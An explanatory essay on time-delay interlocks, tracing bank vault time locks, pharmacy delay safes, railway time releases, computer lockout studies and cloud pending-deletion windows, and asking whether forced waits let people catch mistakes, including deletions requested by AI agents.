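# Time-delay interlocks, from bank vault time locks to pending-deletion windows

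## What a time-delay interlock is and what it must do to catch a mistake

A time-delay interlock blocks an irreversible step until a set time has passed, no matter who requests it. Banks have used them on vault doors since the 1870s. Cloud companies now use them before destroying a customer's encryption keys or stored data, and some cryptocurrency systems use them before moving money. The delay gives people time to intervene. How reliably they do so, especially when software made the request, is harder to establish than how the mechanism works.

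The ISO standard *Safety of machinery* (2024) defines an interlock as a device that keeps dangerous parts of a machine from running under set conditions, usually while a protective guard is open. The interlock in a microwave oven, for example, cuts the power as soon as someone opens the door. Norman's *The Design of Everyday Things* (2013) describes the general principle as forcing operations to happen in the proper sequence. In a time-delay interlock, the condition for the next operation is that enough time has passed.

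Machines also use delays of this kind. ISO lists a "time delayed key release", which releases the key to a guarded area only after a fixed period. If the guard surrounds a blade that takes a minute to stop spinning, a one-minute delay removes the danger without anyone having to act. A mistaken request to delete a database, by contrast, is as dangerous on the sixth day as on the first unless somebody has looked at it in between.

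A step is irreversible once nobody who would need to restore the earlier state can do so. For example, an encryption key is a piece of secret data that makes encrypted files readable. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns customers that after it deletes a key, the data encrypted under that key is generally unrecoverable. But deleting a key can be reversible if another copy exists. A customer who mistakenly deletes a regional replica of a key can make another from the primary.

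An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions through tools, such as commands and calls to online services. Most of those calls go through an application programming interface (API), the set of requests a service accepts from other programs. A person deleting a database might have to click through a web page that shows a warning, but an agent sends a short message to the API, and the service carries out the request if the agent's credentials are valid.

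The available measurements suggest that few agent actions are irreversible. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company's model Claude classified 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents, and 0.8% of them, about 8,000, appeared irreversible. The figure is rough because Claude judged each call in isolation, and Anthropic's example is an email to a customer, which a deletion window would not help with. The paper's findings on how users supervise agents are more relevant to delays. In Anthropic's coding tool, new users let the agent run without approving its actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They had moved from checking actions beforehand to stepping in when something went wrong, which only works if the harm can still be prevented or undone.

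### Three clocks

Delays differ in what starts them. A time lock keeps a vault shut until a set hour, even if someone enters the correct combination. For example, a bank can set the lock on Friday evening to keep the vault shut until eight on Monday. ULSE's *Delayed-Action Timelocks* (1999), an American safety standard, covers locks that a user can set for 120 hours or more.

A delay lock starts counting when an authorised person asks to open it. A shop manager dials the safe's combination and then waits fifteen minutes, which *Holdup Delay Locks* (Dunckel, 1988) gives as the usual setting in a range from four to thirty minutes. The lock maker ASSA ABLOY makes the same distinction between time locks and delay locks. A resource is pending deletion when someone has requested its deletion but the provider has not yet carried it out. This wait also starts with the request, but it lasts longer.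 If a customer asks AWS on 1 March to delete a key and accepts the default wait of 30 days, the key survives until 31 March, or up to a day longer.

With a retention lock, the delay starts when the record is made. A file stored on 1 June under a 30-day lock cannot be deleted until 1 July. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes this calculation. In the strictest mode, the lock applies even to the root user, the login with full control of the account.

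Only a clock that starts at the request guarantees the same wait every time. Under a 30-day retention lock, a 29-day-old file has one day of protection left, and a 31-day-old file has none, so an agent can delete it immediately. A retention lock also doesn't hold requests in a queue where someone might review them. AWS returns an error to anyone who tries to permanently erase a locked version, but the same request succeeds if repeated after the lock expires. AWS also offers a variant that starts the countdown when somebody releases a hold on the file, which is close to how a delay lock's clock works.

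The safe and the encryption key also differ in what happens if everyone forgets about the request. The safe stays shut, because when the shop manager's fifteen minutes are up, the manager has two or three minutes to make a final turn of the dial and otherwise has to start again. Some electronic locks similarly require the user to enter the combination a second time, as dormakaba's *How to Set Time Delay and Delayed Opening Window* explains. AWS, however, destroys a key pending deletion at the end of the window, meaning the time during which someone can still cancel.

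### What happens to the resource during the wait

A provider can disable the resource as soon as it receives the deletion request. AWS does this with encryption keys, which can't encrypt or decrypt during the waiting period. Programs that depend on a key then report errors, and their operators look for the cause. A soft delete can have the same effect, since it hides or disables a resource but keeps it recoverable for a set period before the final deletion, or purge.

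Or the provider can leave everything running until the deadline. IPOR's *Timelocks and Execution Delays* describes this arrangement for cryptocurrency vaults, which are programs that hold depositors' money. An administrator proposes a change to a vault's settings, and the change takes effect only after a mandatory delay. (A delay enforced by a blockchain, or by a program running on one, is usually called a timelock, written as one word.) Depositors who only use the vault have no reason to suspect anything during the delay, so the safeguard depends on a watcher, a person or program that looks at pending requests and can cancel them or alert someone who can.

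Switching the resource off is a much better alarm, although it causes an outage each time the request was a mistake. It is not fully dependable, because the effect can be delayed. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* describes a server with an encrypted disk. When the disk is attached, the server uses the main key once to unlock a second key, which it keeps in its hardware for as long as the disk stays attached. If someone then schedules the main key for deletion, that key stops working at once, but the disk keeps reading and writing as before. The problem appears only when someone detaches the disk and tries to attach it again.

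That may be a long time. In a 2026 blog post on accidental key deletions, AWS warned that a disk in continuous use can run for months or years without a single call to its key. AWS allows a waiting period of at most 30 days, so the key can be deleted well before the first error. An alarm triggered by attempts to use the key would not go off in that time. Worse, an engineer who checked when the key was last used would find months of inactivity and might well conclude that the deletion was correct.

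### Five conditions for a catch

Catching a mistake means noticing the request, recognising it as a mistake and cancelling it before the delay ends. The delay provides only the time to do this.

Suppose a dental clinic keeps its old X-ray images with a cloud provider that disables storage when it receives a deletion request and erases the contents seven days later. The clinic asks an AI agent to reduce its bills, and the agent requests deletion of the images. A catch requires all of the following, and each can fail:

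1. The window has to apply to this request. The agent's command includes an option for immediate deletion, and the seven days never begin.
2. Someone has to notice. No dentist opens an old image that week, and the provider's warning goes to the inbox of an employee who left in the spring.
3. Whoever notices has to recognise the mistake. The office manager sees "xray-archive-2" in a list of pending deletions and takes it for a duplicate.
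4. Someone who recognises it needs the power to cancel. A dentist works out what is happening, but only the owner's login can stop it, and the owner is at sea until the ninth day.
5. Cancelling has to restore everything that matters. The owner cancels on the sixth day and the old images come back, but the scanner had nowhere to save that week's new ones and discarded them.

If any one condition fails, the mistake isn't caught, so the chances multiply. If each condition holds nine times in ten, given that the ones before it held, the clinic catches about 59% of such mistakes (0.9⁵). The numbers are invented, but any system that needs several fairly good safeguards to all work can be mediocre overall. A longer window improves the odds that people will notice, think again and reach the person with the right login. It doesn't help with a request that bypassed the window, and if the provider has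 already disabled the resource, each extra day before someone cancels adds to the damage.

Operators have long bypassed interlocks on machinery. Trains and lawnmowers often have a switch that the operator must hold down to keep the machine running, and Norman reports that some operators tied it down or put a weight on the pedal. He says people deliberately disable a forcing function when it is a nuisance in normal use. ISO also anticipates bypasses, and its definition of defeating an interlock mentions coins, adhesive tape and string. A waiting period can be a nuisance too, because most deletions are intentional, and anyone who has to wait a week to clear out test data has a motive to look for an option that skips the wait.

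Research on how people supervise AI systems has produced a similar list. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives four conditions that are necessary and together sufficient for an overseer to be effective: causal power, epistemic access, self-control, and intentions that suit the role. Causal power corresponds to being able to cancel, and epistemic access covers noticing and recognising. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes epistemic access as enough knowledge of the system, its state, the possible interventions and their consequences. The office manager who saw only the archive's name lacked this knowledge.

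All four of those requirements describe the overseer. The clinic could have had a perfect overseer and still lost images, either because the window never opened or because cancelling did not bring everything back. The five conditions, in turn, assume that the person who could cancel is alert and wants to. It is usually safe to assume the person wants to cancel an honest mistake, but not when the person at the controls is helping a thief.

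### Theft and honest error

Much of the experience with delays comes from locks designed to protect against crime. ULSE describes timelocks as protection against burglary or robbery, with a short automatic delay for robbery and a long preset one for burglary. The patent *Electronic Combination Lock with Time Delay Feature to Control Opening* starts from the case of an operator forced to open the safe.

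A delay can make a robber leave or stay away without anyone having to notice or cancel anything. Every minute in the shop raises the risk of arrest, and Dunckel notes that many businesses advertise their delay locks so that robbers will know about the wait in advance. Waiting puts no such pressure on someone who has made an honest mistake. An employee who thinks a database is obsolete on Monday will probably still think so on Friday, and an agent that requested the wrong deletion with valid credentials risks nothing by waiting. A fall in robberies after a bank fits delay locks is therefore not evidence that a waiting period catches errors.

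A window that catches many mistakes may still do little against an attacker who strikes on a holiday weekend and deletes the warning emails. Dunckel points out that robbers who can watch staff open a time-delay safe can plan around the routine, and that anyone can get at the contents if employees are inattentive during the two or three minutes when the safe can be opened.

Suppliers often mention both purposes together. AWS recommends its variable retention lock to provide a recovery window against "ransomware or accidental deletion". A lock may protect against both or only one. In the weaker of AWS's two retention modes, users with a special permission can delete locked files if their request includes an explicit override, which the AWS web console adds by default. An intruder with an ordinary employee's stolen login still cannot erase the files, but an administrator with the permission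 who selects the wrong file in the console can delete it at once.

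## 1873 onward: time locks and delay locks on bank vaults

By the 1860s, American safes and combination locks had become good enough that robbers turned to the people who knew the combinations. *Short-lived time lock companies*, a collector's history of the trade, describes the method. A gang would enter the home of a bank's cashier or president at night and force the victim to give up the combination. Most banks were in fairly rural places without telephones or central alarms, so the gang had until morning to empty the safe. Some gangs afterwards killed the victim or shut them in the vault to suffocate. The Circuit Court for the District of Connecticut, in *Yale Lock Manuf'g Co. and Others v. Norwich Nat. Bank* (1881), dated the start of these "masked burglaries" to 1866.

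James Sargent, a lockmaker in Rochester, New York, first tried requiring two people to open a vault door. With a design he patented in December 1868, which the Hagley museum lists in its collection, a bank could put two combinations on one door and give them to different people. But Sargent pointed out in a later patent that a gang able to kidnap one of them could kidnap both.

A time lock removes the reason for the kidnapping. Robbers seize a cashier because the cashier can open the safe that night. If a clock holds the door shut until nine in the morning, no threat will open it sooner, and robbers who decide to wait must hold a hostage until the town is awake and the staff are arriving. The bank can also share the combination among more employees, since none of them can come back at night and use it. (Some Bitcoin vaults, which delay withdrawals, later used the same idea against coercion.)

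A time lock protects people from being coerced only if the robbers know about it in advance. At Great Barrington, burglars had already forced someone to open the combination lock when they heard the time lock ticking behind it and gave up without the money. Banks that owned a time lock advertised it prominently.

### Sargent's lock

Clock-controlled locks existed by 1831, according to Invention & Technology's *The Glory Of American Locks*, and the Connecticut court named one by Rutherford among the earlier locks that opened a safe at a preset hour. Two Massachusetts banks installed Amos Holbrook's version in 1858, and it foiled a burglary that year, but Holbrook made fewer than a dozen. Bankers were reluctant to buy a lock that would also keep them out. In the early locks, nothing else held the door once the clock released the bolts, so the owner had to be there at the preset hour.

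In response, Sargent put a time lock and a combination lock on the same door, each blocking the same bolts. Both locks held the bolts at night, and only the combination lock held them during the day. According to *The Origins of the S&G Time Lock*, by the safe dealer Safeguard Safes, Sargent built his first time lock in 1873 from lock parts and two kitchen clocks. He fitted it himself to the vault of the First National Bank in Morrison, Illinois, on 26 May 1874, and the bank used it for nearly forty years.

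Sargent's patent *Improvement in time-locks* (1875) explains the mechanism, in a layout somewhat different from the one his company sold. If a bank closes at five on Saturday afternoon and reopens at nine on Monday, the lock must run for forty hours. With the vault door still open, the cashier uses a key to turn a dial backwards from 0 to 40, which also winds the clock. The cashier then turns the time lock's own small bolt upwards until a pivoted catch, called a dog, hooks under it and holds it. When the cashier shuts the door and throws the main bolts into the frame, a spring moves part of the small bolt into the path of a stud on the main bolts, so the main bolts can no longer slide back.

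Over the weekend the clock turns the dial forward again. When it reaches 0, a pin on the dial strikes an arm of the dog and knocks the dog loose. A spring then turns the small bolt until its socket lines up with the stud. The main bolts now have room to withdraw, but they stay in place until someone dials the combination.

The same turn of the key wound and set the lock, so nobody could set it and forget to wind it, but somebody could forget to set it at all. Sargent called this a serious objection in *Improvement in locks for safe and vault doors* (1875), because an unset time lock gave no protection against anyone who had the combination. He added a linkage that set the time lock whenever the cashier locked the combination lock. Yale, the main competitor, owned a design by Samuel Little that locked and unlocked at the same hours each day and could stay shut every seventh day, so nobody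 had to choose a number of hours each evening. Another Yale patent, from 1876, put the hour settings behind a locked lid with holes for the winding key, so that the clerk who wound the clocks could not change the opening time by accident or on purpose.

These are all ways to ensure that the delay applies, which is the first of the five conditions for a catch. Sargent and Yale had found within about two years of the Morrison installation that staff could make a good lock ineffective by forgetting a step or by having access to the dial.

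### Two clocks, then three, then four

The worst failure for the lock's owner was a stopped clock, because the bolts would stay shut indefinitely and the bank would have to break into its own vault. The earliest Sargent locks were at risk of this. Their dials went up to 48 hours, but according to *Sargent & Greenleaf, Rochester, New York*, the springs turned out to be too weak to run that long. The company sent its few customers a circular telling them to wind to 46 hours at most, and it replaced nearly all the dials.

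Some makers included a way to open the lock if its clock stopped. In 1852, Scientific American's *Clock-work for Fastening Locks of Doors, Safes, Vaults, &c* described a lock by William Bass of Boston that the owner could open from outside with a thumb-nut and screw if the clock had stopped. The screw had no effect while the clock was running, so the safe's security depended on how hard the clock was to stop. *Lewis Lillie Model 1* describes a similar backup in an 1877 lock that had a single clock movement.

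Sargent preferred to fit a second clock movement so that the bank could still open its vault on time if one stopped. Each movement turned its own dial, and either dial could release the dog. The second movement added no protection against thieves.

The arithmetic shows why bankers found this persuasive. Suppose, using invented figures, that a bank locks up 300 times a year and a movement stops before reaching 0 once in every thousand of those times.

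| Movements | Chance of a lockout each time | Average interval between lockouts |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 1,000 | About 3 years |
| Two | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3,300 years |
| Three | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | About 3.3 million years |

The multiplication is valid only if the movements stop independently. A cashier who sets every dial to 60 hours when the bank needs 16 defeats all of them at once, and an explosion might stop them all. Using more movements also has a smaller drawback, which is that the bolt is more likely to release early. Any movement can release it, so one fast movement is enough, and this is nearly three times as likely with three movements as with one. The trade is still reasonable because the combination lock holds the door if the bolt releases early.

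Two movements already made a lockout very unlikely, so makers added a third or fourth mostly to make maintenance easier. On the early two-movement locks, both clocks shared a single frame, so a technician who had to take one away for repair took both and left the bank with no time lock. In 1889 Sargent & Greenleaf, the company Sargent had formed with Halbert Greenleaf, introduced a lock with three separately removable movements, which could run on two while the third was being repaired.

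The fourth movement came in 1893. The *Sargent & Greenleaf, Rochester, New York* page on the four-movement Model K says that the largest vaults were so expensive to force open that their owners wanted to be almost certain the lock would release. With one movement broken, a four-movement lock was still as dependable as an ordinary three-movement lock, so the bank could operate as usual and schedule the repair for a convenient time. The lock also looked impressive on a large door. Fewer than 300 of each of the two original models seem to have left the factory.

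Bankers had worried about lockouts from the start, and the makers made money from this. A time lock cost about $400 in 1874, which could be as much as the price of the safe it went into. *A brief history of the time lock industry* reports that an annual inspection cost about $10 more, and insurance against the expense of a lockout another $5. It also reports that there has never been a documented lockout involving a properly maintained mechanical lock with two or more movements.

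That impressive record covers only locks that were "properly maintained". The rare lockouts of the period came from user error, such as setting a lock when only one of its movements worked. A bank that did this was relying on a single clock, perhaps without knowing it. Electronic time locks, which makers tried in the 1970s, were less reliable because batteries and other components failed. Large vaults still mostly use clockwork.

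### A countdown for business hours

A time lock doesn't protect a safe during business hours. The bank needs its money then, so the clock has run out and the safe is commonly left unlocked. Herbert Stockwell of Los Angeles addressed this in *Time-lock attachment* (1915), a patent meant mainly for country banks.

Stockwell proposed leaving the day's working cash on the counter and shutting the reserves back in the safe, with the time lock wound for half an hour but prevented from running. A fine wire rests against the balance wheel, the part of the clock that swings back and forth to keep time, and holds it still. The bolts have a little slack, so the door can turn slightly even when locked. When somebody tries to open the safe, this movement trips a lever. A spring then pulls the wire away, brushing it against the wheel to make sure the clock starts, and half an hour later the bolts can move.

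The patent describes what the cashier should do in a robbery. He tells the robber that he will do everything possible to open the safe, but that it will take at least half an hour, and starts the countdown. If the robber stays, customers come in and the cashier has a chance to call for help. An honest customer who needs money from the reserves gets the same explanation, and Stockwell thought a half-hour wait would be no great inconvenience.

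Stockwell's attachment is effectively a delay lock, and it protects the safe less strongly than a time lock does. If a time lock is set for nine, the cashier cannot open the door at midnight. With Stockwell's attachment, the cashier can obey the robber, and the safe will open if the robber waits. The protection therefore depends on how dangerous it is to wait. Half an hour is dangerous for a robber in a busy bank, but a gang that could lock the front door and keep everyone quiet might wait that long.

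The two locks also burden honest users differently. A time lock doesn't inconvenience them on an ordinary day, because it runs while the bank is closed, but someone with a good reason to open the vault at night can't do so. A delay lock makes everyone wait each time they open the safe, even on busy days, so the people it protects always have an incentive to leave it open.

### Delay safes and robbery figures

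Most of the recent evidence comes from pharmacies. Robbers target them for opioids, and many pharmacies now keep these drugs in time-delay safes. The Ontario College of Pharmacists, which regulates the profession in that province, forbids override codes and keys on these safes. A robber could demand any override kept for emergencies.

The strongest figures come from Calgary, where *Safer pharmacies, safer communities* (Alberta College of Pharmacy, 2023) reports 89 pharmacy robberies in 2021 and 58 in 2022. All pharmacies in Alberta had to have a delay safe by 1 July 2022. In 2023, up to 26 September, Calgary had three robberies, all at pharmacies where staff had left the safe open. That is about four a year, some 93% fewer than in 2022.

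That last detail is better evidence than the percentage. If robberies had fallen for reasons unrelated to the safes, at least some of the remaining ones would probably have involved a locked safe, though three is a very small number. The detail also confirms that people are tempted to skip the wait. The president of the college's council at the time recalled that some pharmacists were frustrated at first by the wait for narcotics, and a Calgary police officer warned that people slip back into old habits once robberies fall.

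British Columbia had required the safes in 2015. Robberies there fell from 36 in 2013/14 to two by 2016/17, a 94% reduction that regulators elsewhere in Canada often mention. Toronto police counted 49 pharmacy robberies in 2021, 123 in 2022 and 94 in 2023, according to Global News (2024). Ontario announced its requirement in March 2023. At the time of the Global News report, there had been 10 robberies in 2024, compared with 60 by the same date in 2023.

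None of these places ran a controlled experiment. Regulators acted because robberies had surged, and surges often subside on their own. As a rough estimate, Toronto's 10 robberies by that date in 2024 imply about 16 for the whole year, if they were spread over the year as in 2023. That is only a third of the figure for 2021, before the surge, so a return to normal does not explain the drop. Other police work might explain it. Calgary's police, for instance, had started an online chat group where pharmacies shared descriptions of robbers and their vehicles.

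The American figures are weaker evidence because CVS, the large pharmacy chain that installed the safes, also counted the robberies. It began in 2015 with its Indianapolis stores and reported a 70% decline in robberies there. CVS Health describes Indianapolis as a city with a high volume of pharmacy robberies at the time, so the number was likely to fall anyway. In December 2020, a CVS manager told News On 6 (2020) of a 50% reduction across 15 states. If chance had inflated the first result, we would expect a smaller effect in the wider group, but the later stores may simply have had fewer robberies to prevent. CVS has since put the safes in more than 9,000 pharmacies, according to Newsday's *CVS installs time-delay pharmacy safes at 140 Long Island stores*. In WOWO's *Time delay safes now in all Indiana CVS pharmacy locations*, a CVS executive credited the safes "combined with the other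 security policies and procedures" in the stores.

The effect of delay safes is hard to separate from that of the warning signs posted with them. CVS puts a prominent notice in each store that has a delay safe. The one ABC11 described in *CVS adds time-delay safes in NC stores to prevent opioid robberies* was bright red, hung on the front door, and mentioned 24-hour surveillance and emergency alarms as well as the safe. Ontario's pharmacies also post signs, and the Ontario Association of Chiefs of Police attributes the reduction in robberies to the safes and signs together.

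The sign is part of how the delay works, because a safe can deter only robbers who know about it. The burglars at Great Barrington, for example, were not deterred until they heard the ticking. But a sign could also deter robbers with no safe behind it, at least until they found out. Separating the two effects would require comparing stores that had only the sign with stores that had both, and the pharmacy figures all come from places that introduced the sign and the safe together or nearly together.

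Robbers may also have gone elsewhere. The Australian Institute of Criminology (2020) distinguishes moving to another target from changing methods and from switching to another type of crime. CVS's figures would not capture any of these changes. For example, a robber who passes a CVS and robs a competitor improves the CVS figure. A requirement that covers every pharmacy in a province leaves no unprotected pharmacy nearby, so the Canadian counts would include a robber who switched pharmacies, but not one who switched to petrol stations.

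An older case from Australia shows how hard this is to settle. Clarke and McGrath (1990), in *Cash reduction and robbery prevention*, studied betting shops in the state of Victoria, which had introduced time-lock cash boxes in late 1980 as one of several measures to keep less cash within reach. Robberies of the shops declined over the following decade while robberies of other premises increased. A general fall in robbery therefore can't explain the decline, but the increase elsewhere is also consistent with robbers having switched from betting shops to other premises. *Target hardening of banks in Australia* (Clarke et al., 1991) found little hard data on the value of most protective measures for banks.

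Even so, Stockwell's 1915 explanation for the figures is plausible. CVS's policy chief, Thomas Moriarty, told CBS News that pharmacy robbers normally want to get in and out very quickly. Clarke et al. credit alarms with limiting bank robbers to a very short time on the premises. An alarm shortens the time a robber can safely stay, so a delay that makes the robbery take longer than that leaves the robber nothing to gain by going in.

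The safes could hardly have produced evidence about honest errors, because a pharmacist who opens the wrong safe can close it again.

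## 1935 to 2016: whether a forced pause makes people check

The delays on vaults and pharmacy safes work against thieves. In the 1930s, after a collision at Welwyn Garden City, a British railway adopted a delay meant to protect signalmen from their own mistakes.

Signalmen kept trains apart by letting only one at a time into each section of the line. Before sending a train forward, a signalman offered it by bell to the next signal box, where the signalman was supposed to accept it only if the train ahead had cleared the section. On the night of 15 June 1935, a signalman named Howes at Welwyn Garden City accepted an express to Leeds while an express to Newcastle was still in the section. The Leeds train hit the other from behind at 65 miles an hour or more, and 14 people died. The Ministry of Transport (1935) blamed a serious lapse by Howes, who had taken charge of the box five weeks earlier.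 Shortly before the collision, a porter had telephoned him about a missing parcel.

A colleague nearly caught the mistake. Crowe, the signalman at Hatfield, thought two minutes was rather quick for such a heavy train to clear the section. He telephoned to check, which he did perhaps less than once a year, and asked, "Is that out, Fred?" He didn't say which train he meant, and Howes, thinking he meant the train before, said yes. Crowe could have stopped the Leeds express, but the answer removed his doubt and he cleared his signals for it. The ministry's inspector recommended banning such calls unless the signalmen phrased them formally and wrote them down.

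The inspector also proposed an interlock without a clock. Once a signalman had accepted a train, the equipment would prevent him from accepting another until the first had passed over a short stretch of track that detected trains electrically. If the railway cancelled a train after a signalman had accepted it, the train would never reach the detector and the equipment would stay locked, much as a vault did when its clock stopped. Signalmen therefore needed an override, or release, which the inspector called "objectionable". Using it at the wrong moment would bring back the original danger.

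The London and North Eastern Railway made its release slow to operate. Lymm Observatory's *Welwyn release (manual time release)* describes a box with a handle, which the signalman had to wind for about two minutes until the letter N reappeared in a small window. The first turns opened a pair of electrical contacts, and only the last turns closed them again. According to Science Museum Group's *Welwyn Control*, the purpose was to make the signaller stop and think. The Midland Railway's equipment had used other safeguards, either a glass seal that the signalman had to break or a plunger that two signalmen had to press at the same time. A broken seal leaves evidence for an inspector, and a second signalman may object, but the winder relied on the signalman to reconsider on his own.

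### What two minutes might have changed

In October 1947, Hillier, the signalman at the Purley Oaks box near South Croydon, used a release that had no delay. A train was standing at his platform, but he couldn't see it in the dense fog and forgot about it. When a colleague telephoned to ask about the line, Hillier glanced at an instrument that was correctly locked and assumed it had failed, as it had before. According to the Ministry of Transport (1947), he reset it with the release key "without waiting to think" and accepted another train. The collision killed 32 people. The railway had issued written instructions for using the key, and a special warning the year before.

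Two minutes of winding could have helped Hillier by letting a new fact reach him before he acted. According to the timetable in the report, he reset the instrument at roughly 8.34. At about 8.35 the next signal box accepted the forgotten train by bell, and Hillier thought the signal was about the train he had just let in. If he had still been winding, he would not yet have let in that train, and he might have asked himself which train the bell meant. The wait alone might not have jogged his memory, since he had already forgotten the train for several minutes and the fog would still have hidden it.

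Some signalmen found ways to shorten the winding. In a thread among railway enthusiasts and staff on the forum RMweb (The Stationmaster and others, 2015), one contributor remembered a trick with a poker, which led to a change in the mechanism. Another had heard that signalmen around Hull built a gadget from Meccano, the toy construction set, to wind the handle very quickly. Installers were then told to mount the releases close to the other instruments to prevent this. The best gadget The Stationmaster ever saw was made of wire, apparently by a signalling technician. The contributors were recalling these tricks long afterwards, but their accounts fit what Norman reported about lawnmowers and what pharmacists did with open safes.

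### Why an idle person checks

In *Now Check Your Input* (2016), Gould, Cox and colleagues started from the winder, asking why the handle needed two minutes of winding rather than one or three, and whether a signalman would read a newspaper while he wound. To find out, they used lockouts on a computer. In this research a lockout is a short pause during which the user cannot proceed, not a bank's inability to open its vault.

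According to the theory behind lockouts, people give attention to a task when the benefit justifies the effort. They normally stop planning an action when a little more planning would no longer save them time in carrying it out. During a lockout they can't start anyway, so more planning has almost no downside, and even a small benefit makes it worthwhile.

O'Hara and Payne tested this with a problem-solving task in which people had to wait before they could act. Those who waited seven seconds planned more carefully and performed better than those who waited three. Brumby and colleagues locked people out for ten seconds when they returned to a routine task after an interruption. The lockout reduced errors, and people resumed faster once it ended, presumably because they had used the time to work out where they were in the task.

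The theory explains checking less easily than planning, because planning makes the next action quicker, while checking a number already typed helps only if the number is wrong. Gould and colleagues still expected people to check, because the only alternative was to do nothing. They expected people not to check if they had something else to do.

How soon it breaks down depends on the cost of switching. Suppose a lockout lasts L seconds, and switching to another task and back wastes s of them. If each second on the other task is worth v, and checking is worth c in total, then switching is the better choice when

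v × (L − s) > c, or equivalently L > s + c/v.

For example, if switching wastes two seconds and checking is worth as much as three seconds of the other task, people will start to leave when the lockout exceeds five seconds. This simplifies the choice, since someone with a long enough wait can check first and then switch, but it shows what a designer can change. Higher stakes raise the value of checking (c) and keep people at the task for longer, while a phone within reach raises the value of the other task (v) and makes them leave sooner. Turning the winder's handle made it awkward for the signalman to do anything else, and the Meccano gadget removed that advantage as well as the delay.

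### Planted errors

People mistype only about 0.2% of numbers, so a study of checking needs either many participants or artificial mistakes. Gould and colleagues introduced artificial mistakes while 33 students each copied 240 six-digit numbers from a list on the screen. After typing a number, the student pressed a key that moved it to a second box, with an instruction to check it. In 16 of the 240 trials, the software secretly swapped two of the middle digits during the move. The confirm button then stayed inactive for zero, three or six seconds, depending on the student's group.

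| Lockout | Planted errors corrected | Students' own typing errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 30 of 64 |
| 3 seconds | 62% | 50 of 59 |
| 6 seconds | 65% | 60 of 78 |

Almost all the improvement came with the first three seconds. After the researchers excluded one student, the groups had only ten or eleven each, so the difference between 62% and 65% is too small to mean much. On their own typing errors, the six-second group did slightly worse than the three-second group.

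It is more sobering that students who had six seconds to find the planted errors still missed a third of them. The right and wrong numbers were on the same screen, and the students had been told to compare them. They were alone in a cubicle with little else to do, and none of them left the task window during a lockout. It is hard to imagine better conditions for checking work this dull.

For the second experiment, Gould and colleagues recruited 202 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each did the same task at home for $2, with 80 numbers and eight planted errors. The lockouts ranged from zero to ten seconds in steps of a tenth of a second, with two workers at each length. The researchers excluded four workers who got every number wrong and three who typed the first digit, then moved to the checking box and typed the rest there, a shortcut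 one of the students had also found.

Longer lockouts also helped the online workers, but less than they helped the students in the lab. The lab results imply that a six-second lockout cuts missed errors by about half, and the online results imply a cut of about a quarter. Lockout length explained 13% of the variation between students and 3% of the variation between workers. Overall, the workers caught 53% of the planted errors. Of the 195 workers, 49 caught none and 37 caught all eight.

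The software also recorded when workers switched away from the task window. During lockouts, 91 workers did so a total of 880 times, and the other 104 never did. Half of the 91 switched away about three times or fewer, and 26 did so ten times or more. The researchers' fitted curve predicts fewer than one switch per worker over the whole session only if the lockout is about half a second or less. The prediction reaches two switches at about three seconds and ten at about nine seconds, so it doubles roughly every 2.6 seconds. Workers probably turned away from the task more often than these numbers show, because the software could not detect when they looked at a phone or a television.

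Gould and colleagues conclude that switching made the lockouts less effective. This is plausible, but they don't report whether the workers who switched were the ones who missed the errors. The two experiments also differed in other ways. For instance, the students had an experimenter nearby, and the workers typed more accurately to begin with. Within the range tested, workers with longer lockouts missed fewer errors on average than workers with shorter ones, although a ten-second lockout was annoying and inefficient.

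Most workers found the lockouts frustrating. They also tended to agree strongly that they had used the time to check their input, yet the group missed nearly half of the planted errors. A manager who asks staff whether they review pending requests may get a similarly confident answer.

### Two and a half seconds in the emergency department

An emergency doctor looks after several patients at once and can easily order a scan or a drug in the wrong patient's record. *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System* (Green, Hripcsak and colleagues, 2015) examined a safeguard that used a short delay in five New York emergency departments, which together received 250,000 visits a year. Each time a doctor or other staff member began entering orders, a box appeared with the patient's full name, date of birth and record number. The user had to confirm the patient's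 identity and could not close the box for 2.5 seconds.

Wrong-patient orders fell by 30% immediately, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 orders according to NEJM Journal Watch. Two years later the rate was still 24.8% below its original level, which is encouraging because people might learn to ignore a box they see many times a day. The hospitals did not randomly assign staff to see the box, so the researchers also compared the emergency departments with inpatient wards over the same period and still found the initial reduction.

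Users looked at the box for an average of 4.2 seconds, well over the compulsory 2.5. This added up to an average of 2.1 minutes per shift, and to 1.5 hours of physician time for each wrong-patient order prevented. At that rate, a doctor would see about 30 boxes per shift and work about 43 shifts, viewing nearly 1,300 boxes in all, for every error the system prevented. The title of an editorial published with the study (Wears, 2015) begins *Just a few seconds of your time* and ends with the objection, "at least 130 million times a year". At the average viewing time, that many boxes would take about 150,000 hours.

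Whether averting an error is worth 1.5 hours depends on what counts as an error. Nobody can count all the orders that doctors place for the wrong patient, because some go unnoticed. Green and colleagues instead counted a pattern called retract-and-reorder, in which someone cancels an order within ten minutes and then places the same order for a different patient within the next ten. In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (2013), Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues checked 223 such events and confirmed 170, or 76%, as wrong-patient orders.

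By definition, these are errors that somebody caught. The 1.5 hours prevented a mistake that the doctor would have cancelled within ten minutes anyway. The safeguard is valuable only if it also prevents the mistakes that nobody notices. *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* defends the assumption that it does by arguing that near misses have the same causes as harmful errors. That is reasonable, but the errors people notice within ten minutes are probably the more obvious ones, and a quick look at a name may prevent those more often than the rest.

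### How much of the effect is delay?

Green's box interrupted the user, displayed the patient's details, prompted for confirmation and imposed a wait. The study can't show how much the wait contributed, since no department had the same box without the wait.

An experiment by Adelman and colleagues gives a rough idea of whether a forced pause makes people check. They randomly assigned 4,028 doctors and other providers to one of three groups and followed 901,776 ordering sessions. The first group ordered as usual. The second saw an alert with the patient's name, gender and age, and could dismiss it with one click. The third had to type in the patient's initials, gender and age before they could reach the order screen. Compared with the first group, the odds of a retract-and-reorder event were 16% lower with the one-click alert and 40% lower with the typing requirement.

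Neither group had a compulsory wait. If one click achieves 16% and Green's box achieved 30%, the delay might account for about half of Green's effect. But the uncertainty on Adelman's 16% runs from 2% to 28%, so the delay's share could be almost nothing or nearly everything. The hospitals, staff and on-screen details also differed.

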